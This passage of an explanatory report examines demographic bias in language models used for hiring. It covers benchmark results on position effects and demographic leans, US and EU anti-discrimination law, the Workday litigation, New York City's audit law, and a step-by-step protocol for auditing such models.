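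| Model | Equal when deciding, hiring | Equal when predicting, hiring | Separation, hiring | Average separation, six settings | Average when free not to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 | +0.12 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.07 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
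| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.89 | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

A high score means that a model typically predicts unequal outcomes but recommends equal ones. Its forecasts are then a poor guide to its recommendations, so asking it who will probably get the job may reveal little about its values. A low score is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 predicted equal outcomes for every pair of job applicants, which could be a refusal to acknowledge discrimination or a reasonable forecast. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, large American employers contacted applicants with White and Black names at similar rates, so "about equally likely" is a fair prediction for a single pair. The score does not measure whether a prediction is accurate.

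The decisions depended heavily on whether the model had to choose. In hiring and housing, the models declined to choose in 4% to 53% of scenarios when the decision prompt ended with an instruction to select one candidate, and in 73% to 100% without that instruction. Most of the choices made under the instruction therefore come from models that would otherwise have declined, much as GPT-4o stopped ranking countries once it could answer "No preference". But an employer with one vacancy can't accept a tie, so the way a model breaks ties affects real people.

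Mostly, the models broke them by position. The main experiment always listed the privileged candidate first, and Bhargava and colleagues then repeated it with the order reversed. They scored the direction of the choices from −1, if every choice favoured the disadvantaged candidate, to +1, if every choice favoured the privileged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in hiring when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when that candidate came second. Half the sum gives the demographic lean and half the difference gives the effect of position:

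demographic lean = (0.68 − 0.91) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.11

position effect = (0.68 + 0.91) ÷ 2 ≈ +0.80

The model strongly favours whichever candidate comes first and leans slightly towards the disadvantaged, so a test using only the original order would have wrongly suggested a strong preference for privileged candidates. All six models showed the same pattern in hiring, with position effects from +0.42 to +0.80 and demographic leans from −0.11 to −0.58. The lean fits the audits that found advantages for women and Black applicants, but the candidates usually differed in several characteristics at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

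The education scenarios give better evidence of a real preference, because nearly all of them let the model give both applicants what they wanted. Mistral Large 3 still treated the two differently in 37% of its decisions, and almost all of those favoured the disadvantaged applicant. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 26%, and all of those favoured the disadvantaged applicant. In criminal justice, customer service and content moderation, the models almost always made the same decision for both people. A general preference for disadvantaged people should have appeared there too.

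The scores also depend on the wording of the prompts, so the benchmark can compare models under one set of prompts, but its scores are not fixed properties of the models. In a simplified version of the prompts, deleting "likely" from the request for a prediction cut GPT-OSS 120B's average separation from +0.51 to +0.06. Deleting "should" from the request for a decision made almost no difference, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker.

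### Treatment and impact in American law

The law limits which standards of fairness an employer can choose. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, using an apparently neutral practice that excludes one group much more often and that the needs of the job don't justify. A model that lowers a score because the résumé has a woman's name on it could be engaging in disparate treatment, while one that marks down career breaks, which mothers take more often than fathers, could have a disparate impact even if it never sees the name.

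Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of that person's race or sex. That wording covers White applicants and men as fully as Black applicants and women. The Supreme Court applied the law to White workers in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976). In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected a rule that required more evidence from members of majority groups.

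A man who lost a job because a model favoured women could therefore sue. He would have to prove that the employer acted because of his sex, and it is unclear how courts will apply that requirement to an employer that didn't know about the tilt. The employer can't cancel the tilt by adding points to men's scores, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test results by race or sex.

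The law leaves some room for the second standard. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let a public employer consider sex under a limited plan to bring women into jobs where they were scarce. An unplanned tilt that applies in every occupation is very different from such a plan. Federal law also lets employers favour disabled applicants or those aged 40 and over, but forbids them to penalise either group, so the disability penalty is a legal risk as well as a moral fault.

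Disparate impact has lost much of its federal support. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing it contradicts Title VII. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, and the most important lawsuit about hiring software relies on disparate impact.

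### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its platform (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). He argues that Workday is liable as the employers' "agent", and does not allege that it was the employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

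The claims have since grown to cover sex as well as race, age and disability. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that under this ruling a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also allowed a claim that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave, which removing a disability label would not prevent.

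More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and reject wider class claims, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

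That comparison proves little about bias, because employers that use the features may differ from those that don't. The plaintiffs' evidence is also limited, because their expert had no data on applicants' ages. Sending matched applications through the software would test for bias more directly. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do.

### Audits required by law

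New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* sets out. The audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selected women 13% more often than men, the average tilt in the experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler, the men's ratio would be

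1 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 0.88

This is well above the four-fifths guideline of 0.80. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool. The law requires audits to cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so an audit can comply without examining disability or age, where the penalties are clearest. Selection rates also reflect differences between the people who applied, as well as the tool's behaviour, so the ratio alone can't establish whether the tool treats groups equally.

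Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. State auditors called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency that has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and has algorithmic decisions among its priorities. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Mills also reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

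The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must design the software so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so employers may need to check which date applies to them.

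European equality law is also more open to preferences between equally qualified candidates. In *Marschall* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted a German rule that favoured equally qualified women for promotion where they were under-represented, as long as the employer also considered reasons specific to an individual male candidate. A model that favours women regardless of occupation, even over slightly better qualified men, would not meet those conditions.

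### An audit protocol

An audit needs more than a table of selection rates to support a conclusion about a model's values. The order of the steps matters, because choices auditors make after seeing the results can change the conclusion.

1. State the standard. Before collecting data, the auditor should say which groups the audit covers, whether the model may favour a disadvantaged candidate in a tie, and how large a difference would matter. The groups should include disabled and older applicants. Without this step, an auditor who finds a tilt can pick whichever standard the model happens to meet.

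2. Test both directions. The audit should look for advantages as well as penalties, and include decisions where being chosen is bad. It should also give each group's candidate the better record equally often. The coefficients published by Wang, Shen and Thaler imply that a woman with one extra year of experience beats an otherwise identical man about 65% of the time, while a man with the same extra year wins about 60%. A test that only ever made the man stronger would show the better candidate usually winning and might miss the difference.

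3. Vary the cue, the format and the order. The same applications should go through with an explicit label, with a name and with indirect clues such as hobbies. The model should rate them singly and compare them in pairs, with and without the option of a tie, and see each pair in both orders. Results for each version belong in the report separately, because an average can hide a reversal. The employer's own prompt and job adverts should be among the versions.

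4. Plant known disparities. Running the analysis on data with an artificial tilt shows whether it could find a real one. A calculation beforehand also helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt at the usual 5% level, a forced-choice test needs roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ (*p* − 0.5)² independent pairs, where *p* is the share of choices that go to the favoured group. If women win 53% of the time, that is about 2,200 pairs. If they win 51.5%, it is about 8,700. An audit of a few hundred pairs that finds nothing has shown very little.

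5. Elicit beliefs. The auditor should ask the model who is likely to be hired, who should be hired and who would do the job better, in separate requests. The answers may be uninformative, as GPT-5.5's uniform predictions suggest. The more reliable check is to state in the prompt that both groups perform equally well in the job, then see whether the tilt remains.

6. Compare training stages. An employer can't do this with a commercial model, but its developer can run the same test on the base model and after each stage of post-training. Outsiders may never see the results unless the developer publishes them. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running summary of the case, a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney–client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. The developer should also publish what it wanted the model to do, since otherwise nobody can tell a failure of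 training from a policy.

7. Report trade-off rates. The audit should give a trade-off rate alongside the selection gap, measured at several differences in qualification and with its margin of error. If the advantage disappears as soon as one candidate is slightly better, the model is only breaking ties, which some standards allow. If a woman still has an advantage over a man with an extra year of education, the model is giving weight to sex itself or to something it infers from sex, and the result of the fifth step helps to show which.
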